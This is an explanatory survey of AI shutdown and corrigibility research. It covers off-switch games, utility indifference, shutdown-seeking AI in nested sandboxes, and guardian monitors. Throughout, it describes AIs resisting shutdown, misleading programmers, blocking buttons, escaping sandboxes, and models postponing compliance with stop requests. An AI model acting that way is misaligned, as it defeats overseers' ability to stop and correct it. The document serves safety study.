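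The critic doesn't conclude that builders should leave the veto out, because a final off switch might make a sensible designer safer, just as a seatbelt and brakes usually make a sensible driver safer. The switch could catch a faulty AI, and an extrapolated Steve might well see that a goal was bad. The critic is less hopeful for Bill, one of the billions of people with no special connection to the switch. It might be good for Bill if the AI's goal gave him a real say over any of its preferences that concern him. Otherwise, it might only help the builders create an AI whose goal includes hurting him.

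## A shutdown module and the main system's reasons to disable it

The Last Judge answers before the AI starts work. An AI that is already running may have months to learn about its off switch, and the switch has to keep working all that time. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described what such a failsafe would need. He proposed a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands, with code that engineers could ideally verify. An AI with this module should meet three conditions:

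1. The module can override the AI's actions.
2. The AI has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The AI has some small incentive to keep it.

These conditions should hold even if the programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere, such as in the AI's goal, starting beliefs or list of possible actions. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work for a shutdown to succeed, and wants that part to be as small as possible.

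Meeting the first condition is mostly ordinary engineering, much like building the simple verified controllers in aircraft. As Perez points out, a language model sends an email by producing a request that a conventional program has to carry out. Engineers can stop that program by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. The other two conditions depend on what the AI is trying to achieve, and they are much harder to meet.

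### Why an AI might interfere with its off switch

An AI can resist a halt even without a survival instinct. Suppose the grid AI's programmers chose to give it points for supplying homes, and it expects 100 points if it runs all year and none if they halt it. With a 20% chance of a halt, it expects 80 points. If it could cut that chance to 5% by putting 2 points' worth of effort into misleading them, it would expect 0.95 × 98, or 93.1 points, so it would score better by misleading them.

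In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown. The AI might disable the shutdown code, physically block the button or build new AI systems that have no button. The problem arises only when an AI is capable enough to consider such options. In tests, some recent models have interfered with their own shutdown, although Perez notes that the scenarios were artificial and that nobody knows how common this is in real use.

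The programmers could add a penalty for deception, but the AI would still have its original reason to mislead them. It would also have a reason to look for ways to change their beliefs without meeting their definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather design an AI that never has the incentive to mislead, even if the programmers expect an AI with the penalty to find no loophole.

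### Learning to avoid interruptions

An AI can learn to avoid its off switch without understanding what the switch does. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI tries different actions and learns to repeat those that lead to more reward. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, imagine a robot whose operator presses a red button whenever the robot is about to do something dangerous. In one trial, the robot happens to block the way to the button. The trial lasts longer and the robot earns more reward, so it learns to block the button. Hiding the button wouldn't solve this, because the robot could still discover that trials last longer when it locks a certain door.

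Riedl and Harrison measured how many points an agent lost to interruptions in a simple simulation. A trained agent earned 9,967 points in a trial without interruptions, but only 5,655 when a simulated person began pressing the interrupt button. This agent had finished learning and did nothing to prevent the loss. An agent that was still learning could have gained up to 4,312 points by disabling the button, minus any points it lost in doing so.

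In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy they called *safe interruptibility*. They changed a standard learning method so that rewards received after an interruption don't affect the AI's estimates of the actions that came before it. The AI then learns as if nobody had interrupted it. According to Riedl and Harrison, this works only if designers relax one setting slowly enough, on a schedule they have to find by experiment. Perez adds that only some learning algorithms allow this kind of change.

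Riedl and Harrison suggest connecting the robot's sensors and controls to a simulation when someone presses the button. The real robot stops, but its learning program continues to earn reward in the simulation. The simulated task has to be about as hard as the real one. If it were harder, the robot might learn to avoid the button, and if it were easier, the robot might learn to get itself interrupted.

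Both methods deal with what an AI learns from past interruptions. But an AI that can plan could work out that being halted would lower its score, even if no one had ever pressed the button.

### Making the AI indifferent to a halt

The programmers could reward the grid AI for shutting down when told to. In the example above, if the reward were below about 87 points, the AI would still gain by misleading them. If it were above about 100 points, and the AI could give up 2 points to raise the chance of a halt to 90%, the AI would try to get itself halted. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) has to answer the same objection, because it proposes making shutdown an AI's only final goal.

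A reward of 95 points would avoid both problems at first. But if the AI later found a way to earn 150 points a year instead of 100, the reward would have to be at least 137 points to keep the AI from misleading the programmers.

Utility indifference is a method that adjusts an AI's reward as its prospects change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced it with the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong considered how to make the AI indifferent to the explosion.

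In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the AI first takes an action *a*, and the programmers then decide whether to press the button. Let *N* be the AI's score for its normal goal and *S* its score for shutting down properly. Its total score is:

- *N* if nobody presses the button
- *S* + *f*(*a*) if someone does

The correction *f*(*a*) is E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*], where E is the average score the AI expects. The first term gives the AI the normal score it would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the score it expects for shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

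If the grid AI expects 100 points without a press and 1 point for shutting down, the correction is 99, so it expects 100 points with or without a press. If it loses 2 points by misleading the programmers, it expects 98 either way, so it has no reason to mislead them. The AI still shuts down after a press, because the correction is already fixed by then and shutting down earns it the extra point. Soares and colleagues prove that this AI won't accept even the smallest loss to its normal goal to change the chance of a press.

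The same result means the AI won't give up anything to keep its off switch working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines and can include code that stops them when someone presses a button. Including the code lowers the AI's score for normal work by 1 point. The programmers have set a penalty of 1,000 points if the machines keep running after the button is pressed.

| | AI includes the stop code | AI leaves it out |
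|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if someone presses | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 98 | 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The AI leaves the code out because the correction cancels the whole penalty, however large it is. Utility indifference therefore fails Carey's third condition. It can also fail the second, because any small gain is enough reason to remove the module. Carey suggests that an AI might find another use for the button's physical or computing parts.

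Utility indifference also gives the AI a reason to press the button in some cases. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that earns the AI 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5 points if it just watches. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The average score without a press is then 10 points, and the correction gives the AI 10 points after tails too. The AI therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change how the coin lands.

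An AI that can't build an arm might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, to make its programmers press the button. If its programmers tended to halt it just after something it considered good news, the AI would have a reason to change that habit. Soares and colleagues thought that changing how the AI reasons about its own actions might fix the coin problem. They found the missing stop code harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation that makes the AI indifferent.

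Carey also objects that if an AI is always exactly indifferent, its goal gives it no way to choose between shutting down and its best alternative. If it settled every tie by doing what people told it, people would make every decision that could affect a shutdown, which would defeat much of the purpose of giving the AI autonomy.

### The off-switch game

An AI might accept a halt willingly if it learned something useful from being halted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The AI can take an action immediately and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to halt it.

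Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4, and a halt is worth 0. The AI can compare its options like this:

1. If it acts immediately, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15, which is 0.
2. If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
3. If it waits for an overseer who never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the AI expects 0.6 × 10, which is 6.

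Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such an overseer is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. This resembles the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average. An AI in this position has a positive reason to keep its off switch, unlike an indifferent AI.

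The AI's reason to wait for the overseer gets weaker as the AI becomes more confident or the overseer makes more mistakes. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.95, and the overseer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 15, or 8.475. Acting immediately is worth 8.75, so the AI bypasses the switch.

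| Chance the action is good | Overseer's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 10% | 0 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.75 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 8.75 | 8.475 |

At 60%, waiting is better if the overseer is right more than half the time. At 95%, the AI waits only if the overseer's error rate is below about 7.3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same general conclusion with a more forgiving model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

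An AI is sometimes right to ignore its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But an AI that can ignore a toddler's command to stop could also wrongly ignore an engineer's.

Designers could make the AI less confident than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. The loss is greater when the AI has more actions to choose from, so this approach may work worst for the most versatile systems.

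Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that common training methods could also lead an AI to overestimate how often people make mistakes. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose between a kind answer and a frank one may choose differently on different days, and the AI may treat the inconsistency as a mistake. In the 95% example, the AI will wait if it thinks the overseer is wrong 5% of the time, but will act if it overestimates the rate as 10%. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't compare two options.

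*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI can have a reason to disable its switch even when its overseer is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. For example, an overseer who sees only one meter may halt an action that looks dangerous, while the AI knows from another meter that it is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their own result assumes the person is the AI's only source of information about what people want. If it had other sources, the AI might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether to act.

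### When the AI's beliefs or goal are wrong

In the off-switch game, the AI decides whether to wait for the overseer by using its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −15 and a stopped one 0, and the overseer misjudges 10% of actions. If the AI thinks its action is 95% likely to be good, it calculates that acting is worth 8.75 and waiting 8.475, so it acts without giving the overseer a chance to stop it. If the true chance is 60%, acting is worth 0 and waiting 4.8, so the AI's overconfidence has led it to bypass the overseer when it should have waited.

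Carey's counterexamples rely on a mistake in the AI's goal, and he says that wrong starting beliefs could cause the same problems. In his basic example, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows the risky action's value, and the human can recommend an action to the AI. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that causes the AI to count the −50 as +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

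The faulty AI causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which costs the human 2.5 on average. The human can gain at most 2 in each of the other cases, or 1.9 on average, so they lose overall whatever they recommend. Carey then gives the human a chance to order a halt after the AI has chosen the risky action but before the damage occurs:

| How the designers handle a halt | What a faulty AI does | Average result for the human |
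|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | A loss |
| A fixed rule makes the AI obey | Shuts down | A gain of 0.9 |
| The same rule, but the AI can avoid the point where a halt is possible | Avoids it | A loss |
| The same rule, plus a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working AI | Nothing |
| The same rule, plus compensation for a halt, when avoiding it costs the AI a little | Shuts down | A gain |
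| The same rule and compensation, when avoiding a halt gains the AI a little | Avoids it | A loss |

The fixed rule succeeds when the AI can't get around it. The human recommends the safe action and orders a halt if the AI does something else. A working AI then earns 1 in 90% of cases, and a faulty one shuts down before it can do harm. This supports Carey's case for a separate module, but the third row shows that the module works only if the AI also has no reason to avoid it.

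Carey also considers an AI that tests its own understanding by following people's suggestions for a while and checking whether it could have predicted them. If it predicts badly, it keeps following suggestions from then on. But suppose the AI can't distinguish a good action from a similar bad one. Each time a person recommends the good action, the AI records a correct prediction. After the test, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the AI would pass the test and then ignore every shutdown command.

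Soares and colleagues had already warned that uncertainty about a goal doesn't protect against a mistake in how the AI learns the goal. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The AI might investigate whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

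Carey argued that uncertainty alone would keep an AI correctable only if the AI were uncertain about everything that could matter. An AI can't consider every possible world and every possible set of values, so programmers have to use approximations, any of which may contain a mistake. He still thought it quite feasible to describe a system that met his three conditions, though he didn't provide one.

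### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *The Shutdown Problem*, helps explain why a solution is so hard to find. The problem is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Under conditions that seem modest, Thornley proves three theorems, which roughly state that:

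1. An AI that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an AI that prefers a press will try to cause one.
2. An AI that discriminates enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An AI that is patient enough to be useful will often accept a cost to influence whether someone presses the button.

The second theorem matters because designers might hope to avoid the first by making the AI indifferent. Suppose the grid AI is exactly indifferent between running all year for 100 points and running until a halt in June for 50. It then finds a way to earn 101 points over the full year. Because it prefers 101 points to 100, it must also prefer 101 points to the halt in June, which gives it a reason to prevent the halt.

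For the third theorem, suppose the AI can give up 2 points today to prevent a halt tomorrow, and earns 1 point for each day it runs. It will do so if it plans a year ahead, because it gains over 360 points, but not if it plans only one day ahead. Designers could make the AI impatient, but it might then neglect maintenance whose benefits take months to appear.

The indifference argument assumes that the AI has *complete preferences*, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often seem to have *incomplete preferences*. Someone may have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, and still have none if the doctor's job paid an extra £1 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £1 would have made them prefer becoming a doctor.

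Thornley's own proposal uses this gap by giving the AI preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. For example, it would prefer a full year with 101 points to a full year with 100, and a halt in June with 51 points to a halt in June with 50, but it would have no preference between either June halt and either full year. The AI could then try to do its work well while it was running, with no reason to change how long it ran.

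Designers would still have to specify what the AI does when it has no preference. If it picks at random, it might block the button when it gives up nothing by doing so. Designers can add a rule that the AI never gives up anything to change the chance of a halt, but an AI that followed this rule strictly wouldn't give up anything to repair a broken button either. The proposal would then need something extra to meet Carey's third condition.

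A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to a worse outcome in small steps. The AI might exchange a full year with 101 points for a halt in June with 50, since it has no preference between them, and then exchange that for a full year with 100 points, which it likes less than what it started with. It might avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing any exchange that would leave it with something worse. Training is another obstacle, because many methods give each outcome a single number, so any two outcomes are either ranked or exactly equal.

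### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues keep the AI's preferences complete but put obedience to a stop command above everything else. They first consider a fixed bonus for following the person's instructions about shutdown. Suppose each task the AI completes is worth 10 points and the bonus is 25. The AI would obey a stop command if ignoring it meant finishing two more tasks, because it would gain 20 points and lose 25, but it would ignore the command if it could finish three and gain 30.

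A larger bonus only increases the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus could never be outweighed, but it would make the AI useless. Infinity plus 10 is the same as infinity plus 3, so as long as the AI obeyed, it would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

The proposed solution is *lexical priority*, which works like alphabetical order. The AI scores each option on obedience and on its task, and compares the task scores only if the obedience scores are equal. After a stop command, an option that obeys and scores (1, 0) beats one that disobeys and scores (0, 1,000,000). Between two options that obey, (1, 10) beats (1, 3), so the AI can still tell good work from bad.

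They suggest building this order into the AI and letting it learn only the task scores from people. If the training examples didn't record whether someone had given a stop command, the AI would learn to prefer shutting down or carrying on, whichever was more common there, and would do that whatever people told it.

An AI that puts obedience ahead of its task may still try to prevent a stop command. It gets the same obedience score whether it obeys the command or never receives one, so its task score decides which it prefers. Because it can usually do more of its task if nobody stops it, it would have a reason to keep the programmers from finding a problem. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their model treats the person's command as a given that the AI can't influence.

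*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds more layers to address such incentives. The first gives the AI +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for either acting without waiting or switching itself off. Another rewards it for keeping the off switch working and within people's reach, and a further layer rewards it for telling the truth, so that it has no reason to mislead people into pressing the switch. The task comes last, so no amount of work can outweigh a working switch, which is close to Carey's third condition. But the paper proves that being correctable doesn't guarantee a net benefit to people, so an AI could allow every halt and still do harm.

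Absolute priorities are hard to combine with uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an AI with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a stop command is easier to handle because its meaning is relatively clear and engineers can arrange a safe state in advance, such as having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. Still, an AI can rarely be certain that it could obey a future command. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI told to protect its shutdown ability at all costs might use valuable resources to check it repeatedly.

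An AI might also obey the wording of a command but not its purpose. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that a system with absolute duties will look for loopholes, so its designers must specify the duties precisely and train the system properly to follow them. Even "shut down" is unclear for an AI constructing a building. Soares and colleagues note that stopping all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking down the unfinished structure might require part of the AI to keep running for days.

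The AI also has to know whose commands to obey. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If stop commands override everything else, anyone who can forge one can stop the AI. A module that checks the sender's identity before passing on a command would reduce this risk, but the module would have to be as hard to fool as the AI is to persuade.

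Benavoli and colleagues leave open how engineers could implement such a priority in a real AI. If developers trained it into the same neural network as the rest of the AI's goals, a flaw in training could damage both. The AI might then pursue the wrong goal and also ignore commands to stop. Carey's separate module is meant to prevent this common-cause failure.

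## An AI whose first goal is to be shut down

An AI that wanted to be shut down would have no reason to resist being switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests making shutdown an AI's first goal and useful work its second. The designers make shutdown too hard for a weak AI to achieve, so it does the work instead, but an AI strong enough to be dangerous succeeds in switching itself off.

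Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure reaches a certain level, with the AI's capability in place of the pressure. Nobody has to notice that the AI has become dangerous or decide to stop it. He doubts that people would reliably do either, since they might miss the danger, or recognize it and keep the AI running because it was so useful.

### Earlier versions of the idea

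In an earlier mathematical model, an AI seeks its own end if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive. The model, from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), describes idealised agents that no real computer could run. Such an agent receives no rewards after it ends, so ending is worth exactly 0 to it.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.8 for a day of good work and 0.1 for a day of bad work. Every day adds to its total reward, so it avoids shutdown. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, a good day is worth −0.2 and a bad day −0.9. Every day now lowers the total, so the agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. Until then it still prefers good work to bad, which gives it the same two goals in the same order as in Conitzer's proposal.

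Martin and colleagues suggested that this could serve as a *tripwire*, a mechanism that stops an AI when it crosses some line. The AI would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. Designers wouldn't have to define the line in a written rule, which a clever AI might find a way around. But they warn that such an AI would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a fairly safe way to destroy itself.

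Goldstein and Robinson worked on this difficulty by designing the AI's surroundings. If designers worry about hacking, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If they worry about a robot escaping from a room, they can put the button outside the room.

In their version, shutdown is the AI's only goal, and people get the AI to do work by offering to shut it down in return. This makes the failsafe a way to direct the AI, because whoever controls the button can decide what the AI must do before they press it. Conitzer also allows for this version, but if useful work is a separate second goal, the button plays no part in choosing the work.

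Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is an unusually safe goal to pursue to the limit. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips could never be completely sure it had succeeded, so it might keep counting them and making spares. An AI that succeeds in shutting down can't do anything more, though it could still go to extremes beforehand.

### Two sandboxes and a button

A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Conitzer's design puts one inside another:

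1. The AI works in the inner sandbox and communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages.
2. The designers make the inner sandbox slightly weak on purpose, so that any ability that would worry them is enough to break out of it.
3. Just outside it is a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button.
4. The outer sandbox surrounds all of this and is as difficult and slow to break out of as the designers can make it.

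An AI that gets out of the inner sandbox should therefore reach the button long before it could reach the outside world.

The designers need to give the AI a separate way to shut itself down for each dangerous ability. For internet access, they could create a public web page and tell the AI that a single visit to it will trigger a shutdown. If the AI ever gained free access to the internet, it could then switch itself off immediately. For manipulation, they could set puzzles about how people think, with solutions that open the inner sandbox. Solving the puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating the people who talk to the AI.

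Conitzer suggests that the web page might also detect manipulation, because an AI that could manipulate people could probably get someone to visit the page. But a user might also follow the link out of curiosity, which would shut down an AI with no unusual persuasive ability. If the designers made the page harder to reach, they would have fewer false shutdowns but might miss an AI that was only just dangerous.

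### Shutting down quickly and harmlessly

An AI whose first goal is to be shut down might blow up the world to achieve it, or launch other AIs first to make sure that it stayed off. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI that regarded every copy of itself as the same AI might try to destroy them all. In response, Conitzer proposes making the shutdown button by far the easiest method and telling the AI that it is the preferred one. He also hopes to use research on AIs that change their surroundings as little as possible, although that goal is hard to specify precisely.

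Delay is another problem, and putting shutdown first doesn't solve it. If the AI is sure it can press the button tomorrow, it can work today and achieve both goals. Conitzer therefore makes speed part of the first goal. Negative rewards have a similar effect, because every extra day lowers the AI's total reward.

Even an AI in a hurry may spend time preparing if its first attempt could fail. Suppose each day of running costs it 1 point, and after a failed attempt its designers would keep it running for another 1,000 days:

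- If the button works 90% of the time, pressing it now costs the AI 100 points on average. A week of preparation that raised the chance to 99% would reduce the cost to 17 points, including the 7 for the week, so the AI prepares.
- If the button works 99.9% of the time, pressing it now costs 1 point on average. No week of preparation is worth 7 points, so the AI presses it immediately.

A reliable button therefore also protects people from whatever the AI might do to improve its chances.

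Conitzer makes the AI's goal to shut down by pressing the button. An AI that only wanted to press the button might disconnect it and press it forever, while one that only wanted to be shut down might choose a more destructive method.

The AI could also misbehave until people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a worse route to shutdown than honest work, for example by responding with a *slow shutdown*, which leaves the AI almost off, with too little computing power to cause trouble or speed up the shutdown. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures, its designers can switch it off and fix the next version. This is less reassuring for an AI that runs a power grid, because it might cause a blackout the first time it misbehaves.

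### Giving up on escape

An AI might spend all its time trying to escape and never do any work. Conitzer thinks designers can arrange things so that the AI is soon better off giving up. Suppose a shutdown is worth 1,000 points to the AI, and an hour of work is worth 1 point more than an hour of failed attempts. The AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it can solve the escape puzzle. If it can, it has a 90% chance of succeeding in any given hour.

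| Hours of failed attempts | Chance that the AI is able to solve it | Value of trying for another hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 450 |
| 1 | 9% | 82 |
| 2 | 1% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9 |

After three hours, the AI does better by working. If a capable AI had only a 1% chance of succeeding each hour, it would keep trying for about nine days. If shutdown had absolute priority over work, the AI would keep trying as long as it saw any chance of success. Calling shutdown the "first" goal therefore has to mean that the AI values it very highly, but that enough work can still outweigh it.

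Slow puzzles also endanger people who come to depend on the AI, because it might run hospitals and power stations for years before solving the puzzle and stopping. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI solves either right away or never. After it stopped, people might go back to an earlier, weaker AI. But if a widely publicised discovery had shown the first AI how to get out, the older one might use it too.

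### When a proof would be possible

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. He represents each AI by a list of scores for its abilities, and makes four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there is a lower level of those abilities that is already enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. The developers will test an AI between those two levels, and finish testing it before they try a stronger one.
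3. That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
4. The developers will then stop creating stronger AIs.

If a dangerous AI existed, its developers would already have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. So under these assumptions, no dangerous AI can exist.

Suppose hacking is the only dangerous skill. An AI needs a hacking score of 6 to escape and 8 to be dangerous. If a company plans to build AIs that score 5, 7 and 9 in turn, the one that scores 7 escapes and shuts itself down, and the company never builds the one that scores 9. If the company goes straight from 5 to 9, it gets no warning before it builds a dangerous AI.

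Each dangerous ability needs its own exit. An AI that scores 9 for hacking and 2 for persuasion could be dangerous but unable to use an exit that requires a 6 in both. The proposal also assumes that the designers have thought of every dangerous ability, which may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. If they miss one, the only reassurance Conitzer offers is that the AI might develop a listed ability first and shut itself down in time.

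He considers the assumptions strong and presents the proof mainly to show what would have to go right. He can't prove in general that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures would do no harm, because it might shut down an AI that was more powerful than intended but would have been good for people. To rule this out, he would have to assume that people want every AI that makes them uncomfortable to be shut down.

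### Builders who raise the bar

The fourth assumption depends on the developers' restraint. After a shutdown, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, much as the Last Judge's builders might disable a veto that kept blocking them. In the hacking example, if each restart raised the score needed for escape by 1, two restarts would use up the margin between escape and danger.

Conitzer thinks a restart could be reasonable if the developers had studied what happened and learned something that made them comfortable continuing, such as that the ability the AI used was harmless. But he expects that if they keep going, an ability nobody anticipated will eventually cause a disaster, and competition could push them to take larger risks. He defends the idea by arguing that any method that relies on shutting down a worrying AI has the same weakness.

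### When training produces a different goal

The third assumption is that the AI has the goal its designers intended. Conitzer points out that a written instruction is only one influence on a language model. If its training taught it to complete every task it receives, it may finish its work before shutting down, even if it was firmly instructed to shut down quickly.

Current models show some evidence of this tendency. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of AI agents at work and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with software developers.

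In the developer sessions, 61% of these failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In another test, the model Kimi K3 confirmed a request but postponed stopping because it hadn't submitted its finished work. When told to stop because its budget was nearly gone, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. These models had no goal of being shut down, and they usually complied, so the results don't test Conitzer's proposal directly. The results still suggest that a habit of finishing tasks can interfere with obeying an instruction to stop.

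Training an AI to want shutdown could also go wrong by rewarding it for getting close to shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that training may reward steps towards a goal as if they were the goal itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an AI had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but its training had rewarded it for getting close, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An AI trained to seek shutdown might similarly approach the button again and again without pressing it, because pressing it would end the rewards.

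An AI with a hidden goal would be harder to detect. If it could break out of the inner sandbox but chose not to, its designers couldn't distinguish it from an AI too weak to escape. It might press the button in every test and ignore it after release. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their proposal doesn't solve this problem or prevent an AI from later changing its goals.

### The failsafe inside the AI's motives

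The main advantage of the proposal is that the AI itself looks for a way to trigger the tripwire and be shut down, using the same abilities that make it dangerous. Other tripwires have to catch an AI that may be hiding, and their designers may not know what to look for.

This is worth more if an AI would otherwise be likely to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the usual arguments don't show that an AI would resist when carrying on would lead to catastrophe. An AI that cared what people wanted could learn from a request to stop, as in the off-switch game. Thorstad compares such an AI to his dog, which would rather eat something foul but drops it when told. But this argument requires somebody to make the request, whereas Conitzer's safety valve is also meant to work when nobody has noticed the danger or nobody wants to stop the AI.

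The proposal gives up the failsafe's independence from errors in the AI's motives. A single flaw in training could spoil both the work goal and the shutdown goal. Carey's separate module is meant to prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

The shutdown goal may also be hard to correct. An AI with this goal won't resist being switched off, but Goldstein and Robinson point out that it may resist attempts to remove the goal, because it would then be less likely to shut down. If the designers found they had defined shutdown badly, they might have to switch the AI off and train a new one.

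## A second AI as the failsafe

An AI that seeks its own shutdown protects people only if its training gave it the right motives. A *guardian AI* is an AI system that serves as the failsafe for another, which puts the check back outside the primary system. Unlike a box with two meters, it could also judge a plan before anyone carried it out. But its designers have two AIs to worry about, and the guardian may have the same faults as the system it watches.

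### Why a simple device may not be enough

Suppose the grid AI proposes to replace the software in 4,000 substations over three months. If the new software had a flaw that let an outsider switch off every substation at once, the box on the AI's cable would detect nothing until somebody used the flaw. To stop the plan beforehand, a failsafe would have to read the software and work out what an attacker could do with it, which takes much the same skill as writing the software.

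Checking a result is sometimes far easier than producing it. Sha's checker can confirm that a list is in order without being able to sort one. No such test exists for harm, because a plan can do damage in ways that nobody anticipated.

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky compares people overseeing very capable AIs to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it. The child can't judge the applicants' plans but might learn something by having the applicants criticise one another. Karnofsky also points out that AIs may notice some security flaws much more easily than people, and that these are probably the flaws to worry about most.

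### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads work on a guardian that is meant to have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a *Scientist AI*, which would predict what happens in the world without trying to change it. They define an agent as something with intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. A Scientist AI would have intelligence, few ways to act and no goals. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

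As a guardrail for another AI, it would check each proposed action in three steps:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the action breaks the rule under at least one of these interpretations.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the system blocks the action.

Suppose the rule is that a hospital must not lose power, and the grid AI plans to move the hospital to another line. There is a 30% chance of a two-second gap, which the hospital's batteries would cover, and a 0.1% chance of a longer outage. The risk of breaking the rule is about 30% if it forbids any gap, but 0.1% if it forbids only gaps that outlast the batteries.

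A guardian that gave the strict reading a 10% chance of being the intended one could average the two risks, get about 3%, and approve the move if its threshold were 5%. Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, the strict reading counts in full as long as it is plausible, so the guardian blocks the move and people can clarify what they meant. The system could also hand the job to a simpler AI with narrower limits, much as a Simplex monitor switches to its verified controller.

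AI companies already use some models to monitor others, and in the short term Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models for this job. In the long term, they would train a guardian from scratch, because language models learn by imitating people, who have goals and sometimes lie. If twenty engineers write that a valve is safe, a model that imitates them learns to write the same. A Scientist AI would instead treat the reports as evidence and consider what might explain them, such as the valve being safe or the engineers being under pressure to finish on time.

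The proposal includes several measures to keep goals from developing anyway:

- Training fits the system to a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what its answers bring about.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan from one to the next.
- Designers can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes the point of giving an answer for its effect.
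- Training favours short theories, and a hidden agenda makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less plausible at the outset.

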